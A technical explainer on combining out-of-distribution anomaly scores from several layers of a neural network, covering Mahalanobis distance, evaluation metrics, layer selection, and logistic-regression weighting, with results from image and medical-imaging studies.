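# Combining Anomaly Scores from Several Network Layers into One Detector

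## What does it mean to combine anomaly scores across layers?

An out-of-distribution detector is added to a neural network to flag inputs unlike those the network was trained on. A classifier needs one because it assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on, often with high confidence, even when the input belongs to none of them. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs will label an X-ray "cat" or "dog". Many detectors examine only the network's output or its last layer. A multi-layer detector computes an anomaly score at each of several layers, merges the scores into a single number, and compares that number with a threshold.

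Combining the scores takes some thought because they often disagree and may be on different scales. The same image may look ordinary at one layer and very strange at another.

### Layers, activations and pooling

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes the numbers produced by the previous layer and computes new ones, its activations. In an image classifier, the activations of early layers depend mostly on edges, colours and textures, and those of later layers on objects and their parts. The last layer produces one number per class.

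Most of the evidence on multi-layer detection comes from convolutional networks, which arrange a layer's activations in a feature map with F channels. Each channel is an H × W grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. A map with 64 channels of 32 × 32 holds 65,536 numbers, and a table of how these vary together would have more than four billion entries, so detectors usually shrink the map first. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces each channel with its average over all positions. This step, called average pooling, reduces the example map to a vector of 64 numbers and discards where in the image each pattern occurred. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) tests both the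 average and the maximum of each channel, and builds its detector on the maximum. Transformers, which process text or image patches as a sequence, have one vector per position instead of a grid, and a detector can average these vectors or take the one at a fixed position.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the network's training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier, comes from a substantially different distribution. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), whose *OpenOOD v1.5* describes a common benchmark for detectors, require that the new distribution put nearly all its probability where the ID distribution has almost none. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, so pictures of apples and mountains are outliers for a classifier trained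 on it.

A covariate shift changes how inputs look but not what they show, while a semantic shift changes what they show, for instance by adding a class that was absent from the training data. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that learned to tell dogs from cats in colour photographs. For this network, a sketch of a dog is a covariate shift and a colour photograph of a frog is a semantic shift. Whether a covariate shift should count as an outlier depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry dog as in-distribution, since a good classifier should still recognise it. Hong and colleagues want a medical detector to flag covariate shifts as well, such as an X-ray with poor contrast.

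Near-OOD inputs closely resemble ID data, and far-OOD inputs differ from it plainly. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred other classes, as near-OOD, and their far-OOD sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort by meaning, so they group its outlier sets by how well existing detectors perform on them, which means that "near" on that benchmark is little more than a label for sets that are hard to detect.

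### Measuring a detector

Here, a higher score means a more anomalous input. Several papers, including Lee and colleagues', use the opposite sign, which only reverses the inequalities. Suppose a detector gives twenty ID inputs the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and gives five outliers the scores 5.5, 17.5, 18.5, 23 and 30.

The detection rate at 5% false alarms is the share of outliers that the detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 5% of ID inputs. Here 5% is one input in twenty, so the threshold is 20. Two of the five outliers score at least 20, so the detection rate is 40%.

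AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting half. The example's 5 outliers and 20 ID inputs form 100 pairs. The outlier at 5.5 outscores 5 ID inputs, the next two outscore 17 and 18 ID inputs respectively, and the last two outscore all 20. The outlier therefore scores higher in 80 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%. Random guessing would give 50%.

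A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many outliers at a usable threshold. Lee and colleagues tested a score from the last hidden layer of a ResNet, a common convolutional network, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers. The AUROC was 93.92%, but the score detected only 54.51% of the outliers at a 5% false alarm rate.

The papers use several names for the detection rate. Lee and colleagues count ID inputs as the positives, so they call it the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR), meaning the share of outliers rejected when 95% of ID inputs pass. Haroush and colleagues count outliers as the positives and call the same quantity TPR95. Many other papers report FPR95, the share of outliers that wrongly pass, which is 100% minus the detection rate, or 60% in the example.

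FPR95 also has a second meaning because, as *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out, some papers compute it with outliers as the positives. The threshold must then catch 95% of the outliers, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, the threshold would have to fall to 5.5 to catch all five outliers, and it would flag 15 of the 20 ID inputs, or 75%. Papers that cite one another switch between the two versions without noting the change. Zhang and colleagues define outliers as the positives, so FPR95 as they define it does not convert into a detection rate at 5% false alarms. AUROC is the same under either convention, so it is safer to compare across papers.

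### The Mahalanobis layer score

The usual layer score in this literature is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean in units of the data's own spread in each direction. Write $f_\ell(x)$ for the pooled activations of input $x$ at layer $\ell$. From $N$ training inputs, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$, Lee and colleagues estimate a mean for every class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

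$$\hat\mu_{\ell,c}=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f_\ell(x_i),\qquad \hat\Sigma_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f_\ell(x_i)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\big)\big(f_\ell(x_i)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\top}$$

The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_\ell(x)=\min_c\,\big(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\big(f_\ell(x)-\hat\mu_{\ell,c}\big)$$

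Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated channels, with variance 100 in the first and 1 in the second. An input 10 units from the mean in the first channel scores 10²/100 = 1, which is unremarkable, but an input 10 units from the mean in the second scores 10²/1 = 100, even though both are the same straight-line distance from the mean.

Lee and colleagues justify the formula by noting that a softmax classifier, whose last layer turns class scores into probabilities, has the same form as a model in which every class is a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. They reason that the activations might therefore form such clouds too. This inference is weak because activations of many other shapes could give the same class probabilities. It also concerns only the layer just before the output, and gives no reason to expect Gaussian clouds in the early layers.

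Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the score works for a different reason. They split the squared distance into a sum over the principal directions of the data, $\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $y_i$ is the input's offset along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the data's variance in that direction. They tested this on a ResNet's last hidden layer, again with CIFAR-10 against house numbers. The nine directions of largest variance held about 70% of the variance, and using only those nine gave 94.1% classification accuracy and an anomaly detection AUROC of 88.09%. The remaining 503 directions gave only 20.5% classification accuracy but an AUROC of 94.05%, slightly above the full score's 93.92%. So most of the signal comes from directions in which ID data barely vary and which matter little for classification. A version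 that ignored the classes and used one overall mean also had an AUROC of 93.92%.

The Gaussian assumption still matters on larger networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two ImageNet classifiers on a set of near-OOD images. At a 5% false alarm rate, the more accurate classifier detected 41.8% of these images, compared with 68.7% for the other. The more accurate classifier's activation vectors varied in length far more than Gaussians with a shared covariance would allow. Rescaling every vector to length one before fitting the means and covariance improved detection across the 44 ImageNet models they tested. They tested only the last hidden layer, and they note that most users of the Mahalanobis score have switched to using that layer alone since 2018.

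Other scores can be used at each layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) uses the distance from an input to its k-th nearest training example, which requires no assumption about the shape of the data. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, Sastry and Oore (2019) record the range of the products between pairs of channels over the training images, then score a new image by how far its products fall outside that range. One-class models learn only from normal data. An isolation forest, for example, scores an input by how few random splits are needed to separate it from the rest.

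### Four choices and the use of outliers

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) showed that several detectors with quite different origins follow one template. The designer chooses which layers to use, which score to compute at each, how to scale the scores and how to merge them, then sets a threshold, which requires only in-distribution data.

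Lee and colleagues choose the end of every block, where a block is a repeated group of layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) instead search for a good subset of layers. They use CLIP, a network that matches images with text, and their score at each layer depends on how well an image matches the best-fitting class name. They average the scores over the layers in each candidate subset and keep the subset whose averages are most tightly concentrated on ID images.

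Scaling matters because raw scores grow with the size of the layer. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a training input to its own class mean averages exactly the number of channels, by the definition of $\hat\Sigma_\ell$. Typical scores are therefore near 512 for a layer with 512 channels and near 64 for one with 64, so the wider layer would dominate a plain sum. Hong and colleagues describe a detector for chest X-rays that divides each layer's score by its number of channels for this reason. Another option is to convert each score into a layer p-value, the share of ID inputs at least as anomalous as the given input at that layer.

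An aggregation rule then combines the scaled scores into one. Suppose one input scores 0, 0 and 6 at three layers, and another scores 2.5 at all three. A sum ranks the second input as more anomalous (7.5 to 6), while a maximum ranks the first as more anomalous (6 to 2.5). The better rule depends on whether outliers tend to have a high score at one layer or moderately raised scores at many, which can vary by type of outlier.

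| Method | Layers | Layer score | Scaling | Merging | Outliers used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | End of every block | Mahalanobis distance | None | Weighted sum with learned weights | Yes |
| Sastry and Oore | All convolution and activation layers | Gram-matrix deviation | Division by the mean on ID data | Sum | No |
| Haroush and colleagues | Layers from the whole network | Combined p-values of the channels | Layer p-values | Rule for combining p-values | No |
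| Raghuram and colleagues | All layers, optionally also pairs | Class counts among nearest neighbours | p-values | Rule for combining p-values, or one joint p-value | No |
| Meza De la Jara and colleagues | Selected subset that includes the last layer | Match with the best class name | None | Average | No |

These methods differ mainly in whether they use outliers to set weights or other settings, as the table's last column shows. Outliers used this way are called validation outliers. Test outliers are used only to measure the finished detector. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID images and 1,000 validation outliers to fit the layer weights by logistic regression, a standard method for telling two groups apart. The other methods in the table need only ID data, typically a held-out calibration set for determining the scales, p-values or threshold. Raghuram and colleagues argue that detectors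 fitted to known anomalies often do badly on unfamiliar ones, though this is disputed. Some designers use substitute outliers, which are artificial or borrowed inputs that stand in for the unknown ones. Lee and colleagues also tried this, using ID images slightly distorted to make the network err.

Outliers can influence a detector even without learned weights. Sastry and Oore mention an earlier one-class detector that uses a single intermediate layer and so needs no weights to combine layers, but its designers used OOD examples to help choose that layer for each detection task.

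## What is gained by reading more than one layer?

The layer that best separates outliers from in-distribution data depends on the outlier, and a designer usually cannot know in advance which outliers will appear. Reading several layers lowers the risk of relying on the wrong one, but a layer that carries no signal for a given outlier still adds noise to the combined score. In published comparisons, the gain from extra layers ranges from very large to negative.

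### The best layer depends on the outlier

In 2018, Lee and colleagues gave early evidence that reading earlier layers can help detect outliers. They trained a DenseNet, a convolutional network with many connections between its layers, on CIFAR-10 and plotted the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score at successive blocks. The score often worked better at early blocks than on the final features for two sets of ordinary photographs and for images altered slightly to make the classifier err. They do not list house numbers, the fourth kind of outlier in the plots, among these cases.

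Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, ran a more controlled test. They trained a ResNet to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, then pasted artificial marks onto held-out scans, so outliers differed from in-distribution scans only by the mark. They computed the Mahalanobis score after every operation in the network. Grey squares covering 5% to 10% of the image were easiest to detect in early layers and hard to detect in the last hidden layer. A white ring was easiest to detect at a different depth. When they fitted layer weights to either mark, detection of the other got worse. They concluded that searching for an optimal weighting may be a mistake, since nobody can predict which outliers will turn up.

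Transformers show the same variation. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) re-expressed each layer's activations as a small number of active features and compared these with the average for the predicted class. On an ImageNet classifier, the final layer was best for NINCO, a set of near-OOD photographs, and for ImageNet-R, which holds drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Earlier layers were better for textures and for blurred or noisy photographs. Covariate shifts were therefore not always easier to detect in early layers, or semantic shifts in late ones, since ImageNet-R is a covariate shift and textures are a semantic one.

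The best layer also depends on the type of ID data and on the network. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tested a medical version of CLIP. Early layers worked best on microscope images of tissue, and middle layers worked best on brain MRI. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026) compares two CLIP networks, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which differ in the size of the image patches they process. The most useful layers were often the early and middle ones in ViT-B/16, especially for textures, and the late ones in ViT-B/32. For text encoders, *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) reports that the last layer and the class scores do worse on average than almost every other choice.

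Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, estimated how much the best hidden layer could improve detection over the network's output. They computed an energy score, a smooth version of the largest activation, at every layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. An oracle then used the test outliers to pick the best hidden layer. The oracle's choice had an AUROC of 90.3% on near-OOD data and 96.0% on far-OOD data, compared with 87.6% and 91.2% for the output. It also had a higher AUROC than the output on all 19 kinds of image corruption, including an increase from 56.5% to 83.0% for changed brightness.

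These figures overstate the hidden layers' performance because the oracle selected the best of many layers based on the results, and also selected whether high or low energy should count as anomalous. Even so, across three types of network and four ID datasets, the output beat the oracle's hidden layer in 8 of 24 comparisons. Guglielmo and Masana also tried three ways of merging the energies of all layers without the oracle, and every one had a lower average AUROC than the output alone. The best reached 85.1% on near-OOD data and 89.0% on far-OOD data.

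### Gains on X-rays and brain scans

Combining layers can still help a great deal. When Lee and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 detector with house-number images as outliers, the feature ensemble raised the detection rate at 5% false alarms from 54.5% to 91.5%. The gain was much smaller, from 92.3% to 96.4%, when they first nudged each image towards its nearest class, which tends to separate ID inputs from outliers. They had fitted the layer weights on other house-number images, so both gains reflect knowledge of the outliers as well as the extra layers.

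Anthony and Kamnitsas also tested real differences between X-rays. They labelled half of the frontal scans in a large public collection by hand, trained networks on scans without medical devices, and used scans with pacemakers as outliers. In a second task, they trained on men's scans and used women's scans as outliers. The table gives the AUROC in percent for two networks, ResNet18 and VGG16. The bottom two rows are upper bounds because they use the test outliers to choose a layer or a group of layers.

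| Detector | Pacemaker, ResNet18 | Pacemaker, VGG16 | Sex, ResNet18 | Sex, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Equal-weight sum of all layers | 64.5 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| The same sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Best single layer | 75.1 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 76.3 |
| Best branch | 76.2 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 76.4 |

Summing the layers' scores beat using the last hidden layer alone by 7 to 10 points, but leaving that layer out of the sum improved the result by as much as 7 more points. The sum doesn't scale the scores, so layers with widely spread scores may have had too much influence. The best single layer beat both sums in every case, so a designer who knew the outlier in advance would have done better with one layer.

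Their remedy is to split the network into four branches, each with its own detector, at the points where it shrinks its feature maps. Within each branch, they standardise the layer scores on the training data and add them up. Each branch has its own threshold, and the system flags an input if any branch does. With both kinds of outlier present, the four detectors reached a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for a single sum with optimised weights. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of outliers flagged and the share of ID inputs passed.

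A grid search set the four thresholds using the same two kinds of outlier, so that comparison shows what is possible rather than what a user would get. Combining detectors can also raise the false alarm rate. Four branches that each flag 5% of in-distribution inputs could together flag up to 20%, so each needs a stricter threshold.

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, later used only the first branch to find rulers in skin photographs and written annotations in ultrasound images, because they expected such marks to show in early layers. Across two networks and two tasks, the branch improved on a single early layer by 0.3 to 4.3 points of AUROC. Once the designer has a good idea of the right depth, adding nearby layers seems to help little.

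The broadest medical comparison is by Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-layer Aggregation as a key to feature-based OOD detection*. They trained six networks to outline tumours in brain MRI scans and fitted each detector on 200 ID scans. They compared 400 further ID scans with 7,796 outliers of 20 types, including damaged images, other diseases, other kinds of scan and other parts of the body. For each of three existing single-layer methods, they computed the score at every convolutional layer and averaged the results. On the network that outlined tumours best, this raised overall AUROC from 84% to 93% for a score based on the spectrum of the feature map, from 72% to 81% for one based on average activations in each outlined region, and from 79% to 86% for a Mahalanobis score. The spectrum and Mahalanobis scores improved on all six networks, and the activation score improved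 on five.

Reading more than one layer helped with some types of outlier but not others. For brains with other diseases or no disease, the spectrum score rose from 59% to 92%. It fell from 66% to 57% for scans with ghosting, a repeated faint copy of the image, and from 77% to 69% for images altered to mislead the network. The Mahalanobis score also got slightly worse on ghosting and on motion blur.

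Lambert and colleagues included a check that many studies lack, a set of 74 scans of the same disease from another hospital. A good detector should treat these scans as normal, which would give an AUROC near 50%. The spectrum score's AUROC rose from 56% with one layer to 84% with all layers. Some of its large gain on other diseases may therefore come from differences between hospitals, since those scans also came from other collections.

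This objection does not apply to FRODO, the best detector in the comparison, which averages Mahalanobis distances over all convolutional layers. It had an AUROC of 95% overall and 45% on the harmless scans. The main difference between FRODO and the Mahalanobis version that scored 86% is that FRODO pools each channel to one number, while the other keeps a coarse map. So the choice of pooling mattered about as much here as the number of layers.

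### Fusing layers in large pretrained networks

In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara and colleagues argue for intermediate layers on different grounds. They tested seven families of pretrained image networks with ImageNet as ID data and four outlier sets: plants and animals, textures, and two collections of scenes. They passed each layer's activations through the network's final step, as if that layer were the last, and used the confidence in the best-matching class as the score.

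Most of the networks did best at the final layer. Some early layers of a CLIP ResNet were among the exceptions, but using a single intermediate layer gave marginal and inconsistent gains at best. This seems to conflict with the X-ray results, but Anthony and Kamnitsas fitted new means and covariances at every layer, while the final step in these networks was trained only on the last layer's activations. An early layer may therefore score poorly because the final step cannot use the information there.

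Averaging the scores of several layers worked better, though the benefit depended on the network:

- CLIP networks improved most consistently, with the exception of the large ViT-L/14, which got worse when too many layers went into the average.
- MAE and MoCo v3, which learn from images without labels, improved moderately.
- DINOv2, which also learns without labels, and SigLIP 2, which learns from images and text as CLIP does, improved less reliably.
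- Transformers trained on labelled images barely changed.
- Perception Encoder, another image-text network, got worse with longer combinations.

Combining three to six layers usually worked best. Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute the differences to two properties of CLIP's layers. The layers are less alike than those of networks trained on labels, so combining them adds more information, yet they often agree on the most likely class.

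In their search for a good subset of layers, every candidate contains the final layer and at most four others, which makes 562 candidates for a network with 12 layers. To find the one whose average scores on ID images are most concentrated, they sort each candidate's averages into a histogram with B bins. If $p_b$ is the share of images in bin $b$, the entropy of the histogram is

$$H=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log p_b$$

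The method keeps the subset with the lowest entropy, and the search takes about 50 seconds. Low entropy does not guarantee good detection, because a score that is the same for every input has the lowest possible entropy. The justification for the method is empirical, since subsets with lower entropy tended to miss fewer outliers on two CLIP networks.

The table shows the average detection rate at 5% false alarms for four CLIP networks. Pascal-VOC is a smaller collection of photographs of everyday objects.

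| Network | ID data | Final layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 54.4% | 71.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 57.7% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-50x4 | ImageNet | 54.8% | 58.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 62.8% | 62.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Pascal-VOC | 59.8% | 73.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | Pascal-VOC | 55.2% | 56.2% |

Reading more layers can improve detection on average but worsen it for particular outliers. With ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, detection of textures rose from 42.7% to 74.5%, but detection of SUN scenes fell from 62.6% to 54.4%. On two near-OOD sets, average AUROC rose from 68.1% to 75.7%. The gain was smaller when the final-layer method was already strong. Adding layers to CSP, which also compares images with a large set of unrelated labels, raised the detection rate only from 82.5% to 84.5%.

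It is less clear that the entropy rule explains the gain. Meza De la Jara and colleagues report that randomly chosen layers did about as well on average, but results varied widely between draws. The rule therefore seems to protect against bad draws more than it improves the typical result. They also argue that each ID dataset needs its own subset of layers, because only four subsets were among the 50 best for both ImageNet and Pascal-VOC. But those four, picked in hindsight, detected 70.0% of outliers on average, compared with 71.2% for subsets chosen by entropy for each dataset.

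Rai and colleagues retested the rule on medical images and found it fragile. With fewer than 1,000 ID brain scans, changing the number of bins moved AUROC by up to 19.3 points. They compared the rule with the final layer in eight cases, covering two networks, two ID datasets and two degrees of shift. The rule did better in five cases and worse in three, all near-OOD. In the worst case, AUROC fell from 90.4% to 50.0%. Averaging the entropy over five histograms with 4 to 64 bins beat the final layer in seven of the eight cases.

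### When an extra layer hurts

Meza De la Jara and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, but part of it cannot be right. They state that averaging layers makes the expected gap between ID and outlier scores larger than the gap at any single layer. The expected gap in the averaged score is the mean of the layers' expected gaps, so it can never exceed the largest of them. However, averaging can reduce the noise around the gap.

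A simple model shows when this is enough. Suppose each of L layer scores has variance 1, and every pair of layers has correlation $\rho$. An outlier raises the mean score at layer $\ell$ by $\delta_\ell$ and changes nothing else. The detector adds the scores with equal weights. The separation, meaning the shift of the sum divided by its standard deviation, is

$$d=\frac{\sum_\ell \delta_\ell}{\sqrt{L+L(L-1)\rho}}$$

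If only one layer shifts, by 3 standard deviations, and the layers are independent, this is $3/\sqrt{L}$. If all of them shift by 3, it is $3\sqrt{L}$. Correlation reduces the separation in both cases:

| Layers | One shifts, independent | One shifts, correlation 0.5 | All shift, independent | All shift, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
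| 9 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | No limit | 4.2 |

With normally distributed scores, a separation of 3.0 gives a detection rate of 91% at a 5% false alarm rate. At 1.5 the detection rate is 44%, and at 1.0 it is 26%. Adding eight uninformative layers can therefore turn a good detector into a poor one. In the last column, most of the benefit comes from the first few layers, because correlated layers repeat much of the same noise. This is consistent with the small gains in networks whose layers resemble one another.

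The sum can still be the better choice when the type of outlier isn't known in advance. Suppose there are four equally common types, and each raises the score of a different one of four independent layers by 3 standard deviations. A detector that reads one layer catches 91% of one type and, by chance, 5% of each of the others, or about 27% overall. The sum catches 44% of every type.

The formula also shows when adding a layer helps. If one layer shifts by 3, a second layer improves the sum only if it shifts by more than about 1.2 when the two are independent, or about 2.2 when their correlation is 0.5. A layer at which outliers look more normal than ID data has a negative shift and subtracts from the signal. Lambert and colleagues found such a layer, where their Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 12% on healthy brains.

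Whether extra layers help also depends on how each layer is scored. Karmacharya and colleagues found that they helped both the sparse features and a nearest-neighbour distance, but sometimes hurt the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an input's distance to the data as a whole. They also compared equal weights with several other weighting schemes. Some did better on particular kinds of shift, but equal weights were competitive overall.

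In the model, putting all the weight on the one shifted layer would restore the separation of 3.0. But the designer would have to know which layer that is, and on Anthony and Kamnitsas's X-rays, the weights that suited a square did not suit a ring.

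## How are layer weights learned with logistic regression?

The usual way to choose layer weights is to collect example outliers and fit a logistic regression that separates them from in-distribution data. Lee and colleagues took this approach from earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them.

### Origins in the detection of adversarial examples

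In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) gave each image two scores. The first, a density estimate, is high when the image's activations in the last hidden layer lie close to those of training images from the predicted class. The second, an uncertainty estimate, is how much the output varied when they ran the image through the network 50 times, switching off random units each time. They standardised both scores and fitted a logistic regression to tell adversarial images from normal ones and from images with random noise of similar size. Across several attacks, the AUROC was 92.6% on handwritten digits, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on house numbers.

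That regression combined two kinds of score but did not combine layers. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, computed one score at every layer and used them all as inputs. Their score estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around a point. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

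$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}$$

Doubling the radius of a ball in $m$ dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^m$, so in high dimensions most neighbours lie near the outer edge. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. Ma and colleagues reasoned that normal images lie near a low-dimensional surface and that an attack can push an image off this surface in many directions, which raises the estimate.

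They took the neighbours from batches of 100 normal images. On CIFAR-10, their detector had an AUROC of 98.9% against the strongest attack they tried, compared with 93.8% for Feinman and colleagues' two scores. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Lu, Chen and Yu, 2018) found the score ineffective when the attacker had prepared the images on a different network. Lee and colleagues kept the regression but replaced the score with the Mahalanobis distance. Against a similar attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet, this raised the AUROC from 82.2% to 95.8%.

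A learned weight can depend heavily on its training examples. Ma and colleagues fitted a detector that used only the uncertainty score. When they trained it on an attack that keeps altering the image well after the classifier has erred, its AUROC on that attack was 97.3%. When they trained it on a one-step attack instead, its AUROC on the longer attack was 2.7%. The one-step attack raises uncertainty and the longer attack lowers it, so training on the one-step attack gave the weight the wrong sign for the longer one. With a single input, only the sign of the weight affects AUROC, which is why the two figures add up to 100%.

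### The feature ensemble, step by step

Lee and colleagues' procedure starts from an already trained classifier.

1. At the end of each block, average-pool the activations of the training images and compute the class means and shared covariance.
2. For a new image $x$ and layer $\ell$, find the nearest class mean. Then change every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance to it: $\hat x_\ell = x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x s_\ell(x)\big)$.
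3. Pass the nudged image through the network and compute its Mahalanobis score, $s_\ell(\hat x_\ell)$. Every layer has its own nudged copy of the image.
4. Compute these scores for 1,000 ID images and 1,000 validation outliers, and fit the layer weights by logistic regression.
5. Score each new input by the weighted sum of its layer scores, and flag it if the sum exceeds a threshold.

The regression has few weights to learn. *IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) reran the method using five layers of a 34-layer ResNet and four layers of a 100-layer DenseNet.

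The regression models the probability that an input is an outlier as

$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_\ell w_\ell\, s_\ell(\hat x_\ell)\big)}$$

With $y_i=1$ for outliers and $y_i=0$ for ID images, the standard fit minimises the loss

$$-\sum_i\big[y_i\log p(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big]$$

An outlier with $p=0.9$ adds 0.1 to the loss, and one with $p=0.1$ adds 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. The loss is convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

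Most software also adds a penalty on large weights. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), for example, reimplements the ensemble with a penalty setting of C = 1.0 and uses slightly altered ID images in place of real outliers. The penalty makes the scale of each layer's scores matter, because a layer with small scores needs a large weight. Without it, the regression can offset differences in scale by adjusting the weights. The penalty matters most when the two groups separate perfectly, since minimizing the loss alone would then make the weights grow without limit.

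The intercept $b$ does not affect how the detector ranks inputs, but it does depend on the mix of training examples. Training on equal numbers of ID images and outliers fits $b$ as if half of all inputs were outliers. If the true share were one in a thousand, $b$ should be lower by about 6.9. Setting the threshold from ID data is therefore safer than flagging every input with $p$ above 0.5.

Lee and colleagues also tuned the nudge size $\varepsilon$ on the same 2,000 images. They trained the weights by nested cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on one part of the data and evaluates on another. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler version, which fits the weights on one portion of the labelled images for each candidate $\varepsilon$, then keeps the value with the best AUROC on a second portion. These checks guard against weights that suit only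 particular images, but they can't detect weights that suit only one source of outliers, because every portion contains outliers from that source. Lee and colleagues fitted new weights for each pair of ID and outlier datasets, so each result comes from a detector tuned to that kind of outlier.

### How much the ensemble adds

Lee and colleagues measured the contribution of each technique on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as outliers. They compared the results with two detectors that use only the network's output. One uses the highest class probability, and the other, ODIN, softens the probabilities and slightly changes the input.

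| Detector | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With the feature ensemble | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With input nudging | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The ensemble helps much less when added to nudging than when used alone, so the two techniques seem to catch many of the same outliers. Adding it still cuts the share of outliers missed from 7.7% to 3.6%. The row for nudging alone also depends on knowledge of the outliers, because Lee and colleagues used that knowledge to choose $\varepsilon$.

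The ensemble does not need the class means. Kamoi and Kobayashi repeated the test with the distance to one overall mean at each layer and got an AUROC of 98.3% with the ensemble and 99.1% with both techniques. The regression can take any score as an input, whether or not it comes from a hidden layer. When Kamoi and Kobayashi added the ODIN score, the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 DenseNet with house numbers as outliers rose from 97.7% to 99.4%.

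### What the weights estimate

A simple model shows what the regression learns. Let $s$ be the vector of layer scores. Suppose that ID scores follow a Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, and that outlier scores follow a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean $m+\delta$. Each entry of $\delta$ is the amount by which outliers raise the average score at one layer. By Bayes' theorem, the log-odds that an input is an outlier are the log-ratio of the two densities plus a constant for how common outliers are:

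$$\log\frac{P(\text{outlier}\mid s)}{P(\text{ID}\mid s)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{out}}}{\pi_{\text{ID}}}-\tfrac12(s-m-\delta)^{\top}S^{-1}(s-m-\delta)+\tfrac12(s-m)^{\top}S^{-1}(s-m)$$

The terms in $s^{\top}S^{-1}s$ cancel because the covariance is the same, which leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{out}}}{\pi_{\text{ID}}}+\delta^{\top}S^{-1}\Big(s-m-\tfrac12\delta\Big)$$

This is linear in the scores, with weights

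$$w=S^{-1}\delta$$

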